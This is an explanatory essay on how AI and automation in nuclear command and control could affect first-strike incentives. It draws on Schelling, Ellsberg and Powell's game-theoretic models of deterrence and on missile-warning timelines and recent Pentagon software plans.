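# Automated AI response in nuclear command and the incentive to strike first

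## Deterrence, first strikes and nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, people, computers and links through which a nuclear-armed state learns of an attack and sends orders to its nuclear forces. Computers have done part of this work since the 1960s. Newer software can find patterns in sensor data and draft options for a leader faster than a staff can, and some strategists would go further and have a machine guarantee retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Assessing how this speed affects the risk of nuclear war requires ideas about deterrence that American strategists worked out in the late 1950s, when long-range missiles were beginning to shorten the warning a government could expect.

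### Deterrence and the second strike

To deter is to prevent an act by threatening a punishment that outweighs the gain from it. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), lawyers coined the noun "deterrence" in criminal law for this kind of prevention. In nuclear strategy the punishment is retaliation, and the enemy has to know of the threat and believe it. President Kennedy gave a standard version in his 1961 budget message, quoted in a U.S. Naval Institute article (1964): a potential aggressor must see that "sufficient retaliatory forces will be able to survive a first strike", get through the aggressor's defences and inflict unacceptable loss.

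That formula holds only if the means of retaliation survive a first strike, a nuclear attack meant to destroy enough of the enemy's nuclear forces or command to blunt retaliation. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing such an attack. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) disputed the common 1950s assumption that a few hydrogen bombs automatically gave a state this ability. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that did much of the early American work on nuclear strategy, was responding to a journalist's remark that ten obsolete bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. He replied that the ten bombers would probably never take off. Even at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand almost anything short of a direct hit, he argued, each would have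 about one chance in a million of surviving an attack by ten thousand missiles.

He then listed six obstacles that a retaliatory force has to overcome. It must operate in peacetime at an affordable cost and without accidents or false alarms; survive the attack; make the decision to retaliate and communicate it; reach enemy territory with enough fuel; penetrate the defences there; and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Later argument has focused mostly on whether the weapons survive, but even a force whose missiles all survive cannot retaliate if nobody is alive to give the order or if the order never reaches the crews.

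### Why vulnerable weapons invite attack

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its best-known form. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) distinguishes a balance in which either side can obliterate the other from one in which both can do so no matter who strikes first. He calls only the second stable, and illustrates the difference with a gunfight in the Old West. A revolver lets either man kill the other but does not ensure that both will die, so the man who draws first has an advantage. If each man could count on living long enough to shoot back accurately, drawing first would gain him nothing.

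Bombers parked in the open at a known airfield are a tempting target because a few warheads could destroy them. They are useful to their owner only if they take off before the warheads arrive, so in a crisis he has a reason to send them early. Each side can also work out the other's reasoning. Schelling's example is a householder who comes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave, yet either may fire because he thinks the other is about to fire in self-defence. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could reinforce each other even between two rational players. The answer depends on the payoffs each player expects.

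Weapons that can survive an attack remove the temptation to strike first on both sides. Schelling adds that they reduce the need to react quickly to a warning that may be false. The vulnerability of weapons therefore affects how fast a government acts, because it hurries when it expects to lose something by waiting.

Some weapons create a stronger incentive to strike first than others. Counterforce means targeting the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command instead of cities. It requires accuracy, because a miss of two or three miles matters little against a large city but a great deal against a missile in a concrete silo. Schelling concluded that a weapon that can only kill civilians gives its owner no incentive to strike first, because it cannot reduce the retaliation, whereas a weapon that can destroy missiles works best before those missiles are launched. For the same reason, he thought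 undetectable missile submarines would be reassuring even in enemy hands.

The size of the forces also matters, and larger forces on both sides can be more stable than small ones. In an example from Schelling, a state needs 100 surviving missiles to punish an attacker, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. One shot at every target leaves half of the force, two shots leave a quarter and three leave an eighth. To push the survivors below 100, an attacker needs just over 200 missiles against a force of 200, more than 800 against 400, and more than 2,400 against 800. Schelling called the example greatly simplified and too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races. Nearly thirty years later, in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) analysed actual American and Soviet forces and reached a compatible result. They concluded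 that cutting the totals would do little for stability and might harm it, because the types of weapon and the way each side based them mattered more. They found no undue instability in the forces of their day.

Not everyone considered counterforce weapons a danger. *The Case for First-Strike Counterforce Capabilities* (Builder, 1978) argued that the United States should seek them, along with a credible and advantageous option of using them first, because its interests and conventional forces left it needing the nuclear initiative more than the Soviet Union did. The paper defends the value of a first-strike advantage and assumes that counterforce weapons can confer one. That possibility is what matters to an opponent deciding how long he can safely wait.

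### A disputed word

Writers on nuclear weapons usually discuss all this under the name "strategic stability", but they disagree on what the term means. Some include arms-race stability, the condition in which new weapons do not set off a contest to match them. Others mean little more than the absence of war between great powers. The historian Francis Gavin (2026) reviews the disagreement in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, citing the physicist James Acton's observation that calls to redefine the term began almost as soon as it entered use, and that its proponents have never settled on one definition. The confusion has practical consequences. When Washington and Moscow were preparing "stability talks" in 2021, the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) complained that the United States had no agreed definition of its own.

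First-strike stability is a narrower condition in which neither side, even in a crisis, gains by attacking before the other. Kent and colleagues define it by perception, so that it holds when neither superpower sees the other as motivated to strike first. A situation can meet one definition but not the other. A government may have nothing to gain from striking first but seem to a nervous opponent to have an incentive, and a change in its command system could alter that perception without altering the actual gain. Both definitions require more than deterrence. Two states may deter each other effectively in ordinary times, but once war seems likely, each may expect a bad outcome if it strikes first and a worse one if it is struck first.

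Gavin's deeper objection is that Schelling and his colleagues drew their fears from Pearl Harbor and the crisis of July 1914, which they read as cases of surprise and of governments losing control to military timetables. Most historians now regard the First World War as the product of deliberate political choices, and by December 1941 American leaders had expected war with Japan for some time, even if the place of the attack surprised them. Attacks without a prior political dispute are extremely rare. The objection is strong against predicting war from missile counts, but weaker against a more modest use of the concept, in which politics brings two states to the brink of war and the condition of their forces then adds to the pressure on them or relieves it.

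### What nuclear command has to do

Leaders and their communications are also targets. An attacker who cannot find submarines may still hope to kill or cut off the people who could order them to fire, which strategists call decapitation. This worried American planners a good deal in the 1980s. Hermann, writing on Soviet-American relations in that decade, described command systems that a small nuclear attack, or even sabotage or jamming, might disrupt. Hermann also reported that specialists generally agreed stability would improve if both superpowers trusted their command systems, as well as their weapons, to survive an attack.

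In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Jack Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general of the US Air Force, explains that American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control, the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the means of exercising it. The work consists of five tasks: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces once a decision is made. Shanahan stresses that the actual system is untidy. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more ordinary sensors, intelligence networks and conventional platforms feed into them or could.

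How fast a nuclear command system has to work depends on when the state intends to retaliate. Launch on warning means retaliating on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed; US documents often call this launch under attack. Ride-out means absorbing the attack and then retaliating with what survives. For example, a state might have 100 missiles in silos whose positions the enemy knows. Its sensors report an attack that, if real, will destroy 90 of them in 25 minutes. Under launch on warning, the leader fires all 100 before the 25 minutes are up. Under ride-out, the leader waits and, if the attack is real, retaliates with the remaining ten. If the report is false, launching starts a nuclear war, while waiting loses nothing. If the state also had 50 missiles on submarines that the enemy could not find, a leader who waited could retaliate with 60, and the case for firing on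 a report would be much weaker.

Launch on warning requires an NC3 network that is fast and accurate within minutes but need not survive much longer. A slower network is enough for ride-out, provided it still works after the attack. Investing money and engineering in speed does not necessarily make a network more durable. *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, an early RAND paper, called for forces that could stay in communication through the attacks of both sides "for days, not hours or minutes".

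### Four jobs for software

The the term "AI in nuclear command" covers several jobs that carry very different risks. Software can detect launches by finding the trace of a rocket in satellite or radar data. It can combine reports from many sensors and estimate whether they indicate an attack, who is behind it and what the target is. It can advise leaders, for instance by summarising intelligence or setting out options and their likely results. It can also execute a launch by transmitting orders to the forces or, at the extreme, by releasing those orders without a fresh human decision.

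Most of the automation now in service is rule-based. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes such systems as elaborate sets of if/then instructions written by people, and dates automation in the nuclear infrastructure to the 1960s. Automation has been used both to detect attacks and to transmit launch orders. Neither the Soviet early-warning system that falsely reported an American attack in 1983 nor the Soviet system Perimeter used machine learning. On most accounts, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, but experts still dispute how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In the United States, a person had to activate the emergency message system, which then automatically carried the launch order to commanders in the field.

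In machine learning, by contrast, an algorithm derives the rule for recognising a missile launch from examples, rather than programmers writing it, and often gives a confidence level with each answer. There is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to learn from, so developers would have to train a detector largely on simulations, which Horowitz warns raises the risk of an unforeseen error. An adversary might also find ways to hack or deceive the detector. On the other hand, he says, software that recognises a launch sooner could give the person deciding how to respond some extra minutes.

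Large language models are trained on large amounts of text and generate text in response to prompts. Their natural use is preparing advice, where they may matter long before anyone connects one to an NC3 system. Shanahan judged the models of 2025 too brittle, biased and opaque for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions. He was at least as concerned that an analyst far from the nuclear staff might use a model to draft an assessment, that the assessment might feed into another, and that a president might rely on it without knowing a model had contributed.

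Outsiders cannot easily establish how far any of this has gone. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. In the same article he quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, telling the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while people kept the authority. The two statements are consistent only if using AI to support human decisions does not count as putting it "directly" into those systems or procedures. Horowitz, writing in spring 2026, considers the integration of AI too recent for an empirical verdict on its effects, so analysts have to rely on theory, history and experiment.

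### The question

In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a 1960 essay later reprinted in *Daedalus*, Schelling (2005) observed that the same technology can serve both caution and attack, since a satellite that gives a defender warning may, a year later, help an attacker find targets. He also complained that the weapons of his day had "inhumanly compressed the time available to make the most terrible decisions". Software that speeds up a response seems to relieve that time pressure but may instead add to it.

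A faster, more automated nuclear response could either reduce or increase the incentive to strike first. If a state can launch its missiles before an enemy's warheads arrive, the enemy cannot destroy them and gains less by attacking. But a force that can launch within minutes can also launch by mistake, and an opponent who fears that mistake has a new reason to strike first. Horowitz adds that fear of fast, AI-driven conventional war could itself push governments toward launch on warning, or toward giving commanders advance authority to fire. He expects the most dangerous uses of AI to come from states with the least confidence in their second-strike capability, which also have the most to lose by waiting.

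## First-strike advantage when states move at once and when they move in turn

A leader who expects war must decide whether to attack or wait without knowing which the enemy has chosen. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, this is a simultaneous game. Launch decisions made an hour apart still count as simultaneous if neither leader knew of the other's decision when he made his own. A leader deciding whether to retaliate, by contrast, already knows what the enemy has done.

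### Choosing without knowing the enemy's choice

Each government either strikes or waits. The results are measured as losses, so a larger number is worse. A government loses nothing if both sides wait. It loses *a* if it strikes while the enemy waits, because the enemy retaliates with its surviving weapons. It loses *c* if both strike, and *b* if it waits while the enemy strikes. Usually, *a* < *c* < *b*.

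| The government's own loss | Enemy waits | Enemy strikes |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | 0 | *b* |
| It strikes | *a* | *c* |

Suppose the leader thinks the enemy will attack with probability *p*. If he waits, his average loss is *pb*. If he strikes, it is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*a*. Striking looks less bad than waiting when *pc* + (1 − *p*)*a* is smaller than *pb*, which rearranges to *a* < *p*(*a* + *b* − *c*). The tipping point is the critical probability:

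p* = *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

With invented losses of 60 for *a*, 80 for *c* and 100 for *b*, the critical probability is 60/80, or 0.75. A leader who puts the chance of being attacked at 70 per cent expects to lose 70 by waiting and 74 by striking, so he waits. At 80 per cent he expects to lose 80 by waiting and 76 by striking, so he attacks, even though he would much prefer peace.

The formula compares the losses from two possible mistakes. A player who strikes an enemy that would have waited loses *a*. A player who waits when the enemy is about to strike loses *b* − *c*, the extra damage that attacking would have prevented. Schelling states the same rule as odds in a footnote: a player should attack only if the odds of an enemy attack exceed the ratio of the first loss to the second. In the example, the ratio is 60 to 20, or three to one.

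The incentive to strike first depends on more than the first-strike advantage, *b* − *a*. That advantage is 40 in the example and would still be 40 if the losses were 10, 30 and 50, but the critical probability would then be only 0.33, because even a mistaken attack would cause little loss. The incentive also depends on *c*, the loss when both strike. If *c* were 95 instead of 80, an attack launched at the last moment would reduce the loss very little, and the critical probability would rise to 0.92. A state's response latency, the time it needs to launch its own missiles, can therefore affect the incentive to strike through more than one of these numbers.

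In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. Mutual waiting is an equilibrium because a government whose enemy waits loses nothing by waiting but loses *a* by attacking. Mutual attack is also an equilibrium because a government whose enemy is sure to attack loses *c* by attacking and *b* by waiting. Both sides prefer peace, but these payoffs do not guarantee it, because each leader's choice depends on what he expects the other to do.

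Mutual waiting is no longer an equilibrium if a first strike yields a net gain. An attacker that could disarm the enemy almost completely, and so remove a dangerous rival while suffering little damage, might rate the result as a gain of 10, which makes *a* equal to −10. The attacker then does better by striking whether or not the enemy waits. The formula gives a negative number, so no estimate of the danger is low enough to make the attacker wait. If both sides are in this position, they face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than they could have been. If only one side is, the other can foresee the attack and has reason to launch first.

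Few theorists think a first strike between well-armed nuclear powers could be worthwhile in this way. Kenkel and Schram (2024) describe the deliberate use of strategic nuclear weapons against a capable nuclear opponent as tantamount to suicide, which corresponds to a very large *a* in the table. With losses of 1,000, 1,020 and 1,040, the first-strike advantage is still 40, but the critical probability is 0.98, so a leader would have to be almost certain of being attacked before launching.

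### Ellsberg's critical risk

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, presented a simpler version to the American Economic Association in December 1960. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) assigns each superpower three outcomes: no all-out war, striking first and striking second. It has no separate outcome for both sides striking, so a side that attacks gets its "strike first" result whatever the enemy was planning. In the notation above, *c* equals *a* and the formula simplifies to *a*/*b*, a threshold Ellsberg called the "critical risk". With losses of 60 and 100, it is 0.6, lower than the 0.75 from the fuller table because he assumes that an attacker always strikes first.

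Ellsberg treated his scheme as two decision problems, one in Washington and one in Moscow, connected by each side's estimate of how likely the other was to attack. He declined to call it a game. Each side has three outcomes and one estimate, making eight quantities in all. He complained that recommendations about weapons often rested on the weapons' effect on just one of these quantities.

His example was a proposal to put intermediate-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe to make a first strike more damaging to the Soviet Union. Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy such sites without warning, so the new weapons would hardly change what the Soviet Union suffered after a well-planned attack. But they could do it great harm if the United States used them first. In invented figures, the Soviet loss from striking first might rise from 60 to 62 and the loss from striking second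 from 100 to 150, which cuts the Soviet critical risk from 0.6 to 0.41. The American critical risk would fall as well, because the United States would do better in a first strike of its own, and Moscow would have reason to think an American attack more likely. The missiles would therefore have weakened deterrence on both sides.

By contrast, American missile submarines, bombers kept in the air and hardened or mobile missiles reduce the Soviet incentive to strike first, as long as they add little to the American ability to strike first. They raise the Soviet loss from striking first towards the loss from striking second. Once the two losses are equal, the critical risk is 1, and the Soviet Union would prefer to wait even if it were certain of an American attack.

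Ellsberg also used the gap between the expected results of waiting and striking to measure how large a shock deterrence could absorb. Suppose the Soviet Union puts the chance of an American attack at 30 per cent, and would lose 60 by striking first and 100 by being struck first. Its expected loss is 30 if it waits and 60 if it strikes, a gap of 30. If a lost limited war or an uprising means it would lose 20 even in peace, the expected loss from waiting rises to 44 and the gap shrinks to 16, although nobody has built or moved a weapon. Ellsberg thought a wide gap would also lead leaders to take more care to prevent accidents, hasty decisions and unauthorised launches, because they would see attack as a terrible option.

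This arithmetic shows what a government should do given an estimate of the danger, but not where that estimate comes from. Part of the danger each side sees comes from the other side's fear. Ellsberg referred to Schelling on this interaction and suggested that it matters most when both critical risks are low.

### Whether fear compounds

In Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar, each man's temptation to fire first is too small to make him do it. That temptation might seem to grow with each round of guessing about the other's fear, until it is large enough to make him fire.

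Schelling first tried to write the spiral down as a series of probabilities: that the enemy really wants to attack, that he thinks we want to, that he thinks we think he wants to, and so on. He gave this up because each probability can't be derived from the earlier ones and has to be guessed separately.

Schelling's workable version gives each player a fixed chance of attacking when he should not, and both players know both chances. The chance may stand for irrationality, a misreading of what the player wants, or a launch by mistake. The gains are 1 for peace, 0.5 for surprising the enemy, 0 if both attack and −0.5 for the victim of a surprise. Measured as losses relative to peace, these are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the critical probability is 0.5.

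Suppose each player has a 20 per cent chance of attacking for no good reason. If the other player means to wait, a player can expect 0.64 from waiting and only 0.4 from attacking. Both therefore wait, and because each can work out that the other will, neither has anything to fear beyond the original 20 per cent. At 80 per cent each, both prefer to attack. If only one has the 80 per cent chance, the steadier player attacks in self-defence, and the erratic one foresees this and attacks deliberately. Each player's fear of the other's fear therefore adds no risk below a threshold and makes war certain above it, rather than gradually increasing a small risk.

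This result depends heavily on Schelling's assumptions. He assumes that each player knows exactly how likely the other is to misbehave, which no government knows. He also assumes that when mutual waiting is the best outcome for both, rational players will recognise and choose it. This rules out the other equilibrium, in which both strike because each expects the other to. He admitted that this second assumption is questionable where peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, because somebody may then attack to be on the safe side.

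The spiral appears when people react to danger without calculating. If fear makes the householder more likely to shoot, the burglar notices and becomes more frightened, and both become more likely to shoot. Schelling thought such a theory "physiological rather than intellectual". But he found the same effect in a committee whose members are individually rational. If they have different thresholds for attacking and decide by vote, a majority for attack becomes more likely as the apparent danger grows. A warning system whose operators accept weaker evidence in a crisis can behave in the same way. Governments have committees and warning systems, so Schelling's finding that the spiral does not arise between two perfect calculators has limited application to them.

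In one case, given in a footnote, the steady player stays at 20 per cent and the erratic one is at 60. The steady player expects 0.12 if both choose to wait but 0.2 if he attacks, so he attacks. The other player knows this and attacks too, and both end with 0. If the steady player cannot achieve surprise, he gains nothing by attacking, so he waits and ends with 0.08. He therefore benefits from losing this capability, provided the enemy can see that he has lost it. Schelling concluded that such a state should visibly reduce its own capacity for surprise, or even pay to improve the enemy's alert system. He compared the two states to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on the firm's vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they cannot do business.

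### Taking turns

Schelling then let the players move alternately, each free to attack on his turn if nobody had yet done so. Such a game can be solved by backward induction, which means working out what the player will do at the final move and reasoning back to the start. The result is again all or nothing, but small risks now add up. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the enemy has a 5 per cent chance of attacking irrationally at each turn. The chance that he attacks at least once is 49 per cent over 13 turns and 51 per cent over 14. In the longer game, whoever has the first turn attacks at once, though neither player is more hostile than before. This depends on each turn adding new risk. Dividing a fixed total risk among more turns makes no difference.

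In this version, neither country has to decide whether to retaliate. Treating retaliation as a separate move reveals another difficulty. Country A can strike country B or wait. If A strikes, B then chooses whether to retaliate. In this example, B loses 100 from the attack and another 10 if it retaliates, because A will then fire missiles it kept in reserve. If A attacks, it gains 10 if B does not retaliate and loses 60 if B does.

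Backward induction starts with B's choice after A has struck. B loses 100 if it does nothing and 110 if it retaliates, so it does nothing. Destroying A's cities would not restore its own. A foresees this and strikes, because it gains 10 by striking and 0 by waiting. B's threat to retaliate would deter A if A believed it, but the threat is not credible because B would have no reason to carry it out.

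In a second equilibrium, A waits and B plans to retaliate if attacked. Neither side gains by changing its plan alone, and B never has to act because A never attacks. Game theorists usually reject this equilibrium because B would not choose to retaliate if A did attack. They call an equilibrium subgame perfect when every threat and promise in it would still be worth carrying out when the time came.

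In the simultaneous game, the loss of 60 from striking first already assumes that the victim hits back. A leader who attacks in that game does so from fear, and reassurance about the enemy's intentions could stop him, whereas in the game in turns A attacks because it feels safe and reassurance would only encourage it. Doubt that B will retaliate also makes the simultaneous game more dangerous, because it lowers *a*, A's expected loss from striking first. If A thinks B has an even chance of retaliating, *a* falls from 60 to 25 and, with the other losses unchanged, A's critical probability falls from 0.75 to 0.56. If A is sure that B will not retaliate, *a* is −10 and waiting is no longer an equilibrium.

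With the same figures, A's expected gain from a surprise attack outside a crisis disappears once the chance of retaliation reaches one in seven, so B needs little credibility to deter one. Kavka (2022), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, similarly argues that deterrence depends only on what the potential wrongdoer believes about the sanction, so bluffing is generally promising. It is less promising for an unconvincing liar, for someone whose opponent is shrewd and knows him well, or for a group that decides collectively, as a government does. But collective decisions are hard to predict from outside. Schelling observed that decisions in a crisis may depend on who happens to be in the room and what authority others have received in advance, and that no government has a firm plan for every contingency. An attacker would have to be very confident that everyone left alive in B's chain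 of command would refrain from retaliating. Some strategists would have a machine retaliate so that no person has to make the choice.

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asks how a state can credibly threaten an act that would bring about its own destruction. Schelling's answer was that a government that cannot plausibly threaten to start a nuclear war can still take steps, such as fighting a limited war, that raise the risk of one starting against everyone's wishes. At each stage of this strategy, known as brinkmanship, a government can quit, or hold on a little longer and accept more risk in the hope that the other will give way.

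Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it would run to prevail. A government that would lose 10 by giving way and 100 in a nuclear exchange would run a risk of up to 10 per cent. If both sides know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute side never starts a crisis, because it knows it would have to back down later at greater risk. Crises arise only when the balance of resolve is uncertain. In this account, a danger that neither side fully controls makes the threat credible but can also start the war.

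### The option to give way

Governments in a crisis often concede, an option the table leaves out. The leader who put the chance of attack at 80 per cent expected to lose 76 on average by striking and 80 by waiting. If he can end the dispute by giving up something worth 30, an enemy who was going to attack only because he feared an attack has much less reason to do so. Conceding is then better for the leader than striking, unless he thinks the chance that the enemy will attack anyway is at least about two-thirds.

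*Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell 1989) reconsiders the standard argument that a state can rationally strike first, even if it cannot escape terrible retaliation, when striking first carries an advantage and the state's expectation of war is strong enough. Powell studied games that are completely stable despite first-strike advantages and identified four general conditions that together ensure stability. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on the first-strike advantage, which is only one of several interacting factors.

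The book chapter *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009) defines a large class of games in which the probability of a general nuclear exchange is zero, then relaxes the conditions, starting with the assumption that there are only two nuclear superpowers. A crisis among *M* superpowers is still completely stable if the "threshold of inevitability", meaning how sure a state must be of war before a first strike is justified, is greater than (*M* − 1)/*M*. That is one half for two powers, two thirds for three and three quarters for four. States with the critical probability of 0.75 from the earlier example would meet this condition in a crisis among two or three powers, but not among four.

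A rough counting argument, which is not Powell's proof, gives the same fraction. Only one power can strike first, so the powers' chances of being first add up to at most 1. Each power worries that another will strike first, and the chance of that, averaged over all *M* powers, is at most (*M* − 1)/*M*. If every power needs that chance to be higher than this before it attacks, at least one never has enough reason to attack. Repeating the count for the remaining powers, for whom the fraction is smaller, eventually rules out every attacker. The argument assumes that the powers agree on the probabilities. It also fails in the simultaneous game, where two leaders can each be certain, correctly, that the other is striking at that moment.

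Two objections limit how reassuring the result is. First, a concession helps only if it ends the danger. A government that expects further demands, or its own overthrow, may value surrender at a loss of 90 instead of 30, and striking first, at a loss of 76, then looks better again. Second, Powell's finding of stability applies to nuclear exchanges that a government chooses to begin. Ellsberg had listed erratic behaviour and unauthorised action by subordinates among the ways deterrence might fail, and an option to concede does little to prevent a launch that no leader ordered.

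### Uses of instability

If the probability of nuclear war in a crisis were zero, a nuclear threat would have no force. This would be a problem for a state that relies on such threats to protect its allies, a policy known as extended deterrence. The United States, for example, wanted the Soviet Union to believe that an invasion of Western Europe might lead to an American nuclear attack, even though the attack would bring retaliation on American cities.

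In *Nuclear Deterrence, Counterforce Strategies, and the Incentive to Strike First*, Wagner (1991) used game theory to study counterforce strategies. In his models, these strategies convince the adversary that the probability of a nuclear attack as a last resort is greater than zero, but they do not let a state launch one with confidence. Wagner found that such strategies, which several writers had called irrational, can be rational when each side has incomplete information about the other and there is an incentive to strike first.

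Counterforce weapons make a state's threat to strike as a last resort more believable, but they also give the enemy reason to strike at a lower level of alarm. Suppose one side's weapons cut its own loss from striking first from 60 to 40 and raise the enemy's loss from waiting too long from 100 to 120. Its own critical probability drops from 0.75 to 0.67 and the enemy's from 0.75 to 0.6. In Wagner's models, the policy is rational for the state that adopts it. Whether it is safe depends on how often a crisis produces that much alarm and on how good each side's information is.

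Matthew Kroenig and Robert Trager (2015) extend the argument in a working paper, *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, suggesting that the incentive to strike first can prevent conventional war. They formally model the "stability-instability paradox", the old idea that if neither side fears nuclear escalation, both will feel freer to fight with ordinary weapons. In the model, two states first learn what a conventional war would cost each of them, and either may then start one. If one does, both decide simultaneously whether to launch a nuclear attack. Each would rather strike first than at the same time as the other, and would rather strike at the same time than second.

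If one state could destroy most of the other's nuclear weapons, it would be tempted to do so once a conventional war began. The weaker state knows this and would prefer to launch before it lost its arsenal, which gives the stronger state another reason to strike first. Since both can foresee that a conventional war would turn nuclear, neither starts one. If both have a secure second-strike capability, the temptation disappears, and a state unhappy enough with the status quo can risk a conventional fight. The model has another equilibrium, in which any challenge leads to nuclear war, so neither state makes one. Kroenig and Trager set it aside because nuclear powers have had many low-level conflicts.

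First-strike incentives can keep the peace in this way only if leaders see before the first conventional shot that the war would become nuclear. If a leader misjudges the enemy's incentives, or a border clash begins without anyone deciding on war, those same incentives make the fighting much more dangerous. Kroenig and Trager acknowledge that other models reverse their result. With incomplete information, a nuclear advantage can make the state that holds it more aggressive. If nuclear war comes about by chance as a conventional war intensifies, instability can restrain the side with the stronger conventional army and so embolden the weaker one. Kroenig and Trager expect such cases to be exceptions.

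They also tested the idea on pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992. A move from an unstable to a stable nuclear balance was associated with a 950 per cent increase in the probability of a militarised dispute, to more than ten times the earlier level. However, the measures are crude. In the basic version, a pair counts as stable if each state can deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, and unstable otherwise. This measures whether a state can retaliate at all, but not how tempted two well-armed states would be to strike first in a crisis. There were only 46 disputes in the period, ranging from threats and shows of force to war. The finding fits the view that secure arsenals make states bolder in small quarrels, but it is weaker evidence that first-strike incentives prevent major conventional wars.

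*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that theorists reach such different conclusions because their theories describe different kinds of crisis. It sorts crises by how strong the incentives are to use nuclear weapons first and by how far leaders can control escalation, which gives four models of escalation. Strong first-use incentives can discourage war when leaders would have to start it deliberately, but much less when escalation can escape their control.

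## The minutes between detection and launch, and the steps software performs

Game theorists usually treat a nuclear launch as a single move that takes no time. A real government needs several minutes to detect an attack, check the warning and get its own missiles off the ground. A leader who wants to launch on warning can deliberate only in the time that remains:

decision time = warning time − (detection + assessment + transmission + launch)

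Warning time here runs from the enemy's launch to the arrival of the first warheads. Software can shorten the steps in brackets but cannot lengthen the flight time, which depends on the missile's launch point and path.

### How long the missiles take

Hays (2026) follows an imagined Russian attack through the American command system in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. He puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at as little as 15 to 30 minutes, depending on the missiles' origin and trajectory. Hypersonic weapons and missiles launched from submarines or from within the same region may give only minutes.

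Elementary mechanics gives a rough estimate of how few minutes a missile takes to arrive. A missile launched at 45 degrees that coasts a distance *R* over flat ground, without air resistance, stays up for √(2*R*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. From a submarine 1,000 kilometres away, the flight takes about seven and a half minutes. From 500 kilometres it takes a little over five, and neighbours such as India and Pakistan can place missiles closer than that. The formula leaves out the time the engine burns, which adds a little, and a missile on a flatter, faster path would arrive sooner.

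### Detecting and confirming a launch

The first sign of an attack on the United States would probably come from the Space-Based Infrared System, a group of satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines. Software has done the first sorting of early-warning data for decades. The early-warning radars that the United States began building in 1957 used automated signal processing to separate possible missiles from clutter. By the 1970s, software was recognising the infrared signature of missile exhaust in satellite data.

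China's early-warning satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes, according to the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, as reviewed in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026). American satellites have a much longer history and may well be quicker, so the Chinese figures are probably a cautious estimate of American detection times.

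American practice calls for an independent source to confirm a satellite detection, a requirement known as dual phenomenology. Radar normally provides this confirmation. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the shortest routes over the pole, and others in Massachusetts and California scan for missiles launched from submarines. A ground radar cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon, so faster computers cannot remove that part of the delay.

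Radar coverage is also uneven. The United States has closed its south-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, and Hays reports that analysts worry an enemy could exploit the gap. Leaders might then have to judge an attack from the south mostly on satellite data. He thinks a satellite indication alone might be enough to wake the president, a much lower standard than the one for a launch.

Machine learning might help most where the data are ambiguous. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Space officials are exploring software that distinguishes real threats from debris and reflected sunlight. Both efforts are directly relevant to nuclear warning, but neither puts a machine learning system in charge of it.

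One obstacle is certification, a formal process meant to ensure that a nuclear command system performs exactly as intended, even under attack. The infrared satellites are certified. The Pentagon is adding many more satellites in several orbits, and some of these satellites may contribute to nuclear warning without being certified. Software that merges data from certified and uncertified satellites could produce a better picture than either kind alone, but it would also make it harder for an officer to tell how much of a warning comes from certified sensors.

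### The plans of September 2026

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, recently requested a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes it as software to merge live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence into a continuously updated account of threats. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two.

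The software should also classify threats and identify who is behind them, even from degraded data, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026). It should handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute normally and bursts of about five gigabytes a minute, roughly 200 times as much. The five-second limit is a specification for a future product, because companies had until 24 September to respond and would have to demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment.

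Even if existing software took a full minute to do the same work, meeting the new limit would give a leader only 55 more seconds. Better accuracy could save more time than speed. The unit complains that existing tools are poor at separating objects flying close together, and officers who trust what their screens show need less time to argue about it. In February 2026 the same unit had looked for sensors that could tell decoys from real missiles, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reported. It planned to demonstrate them in orbit within two years.

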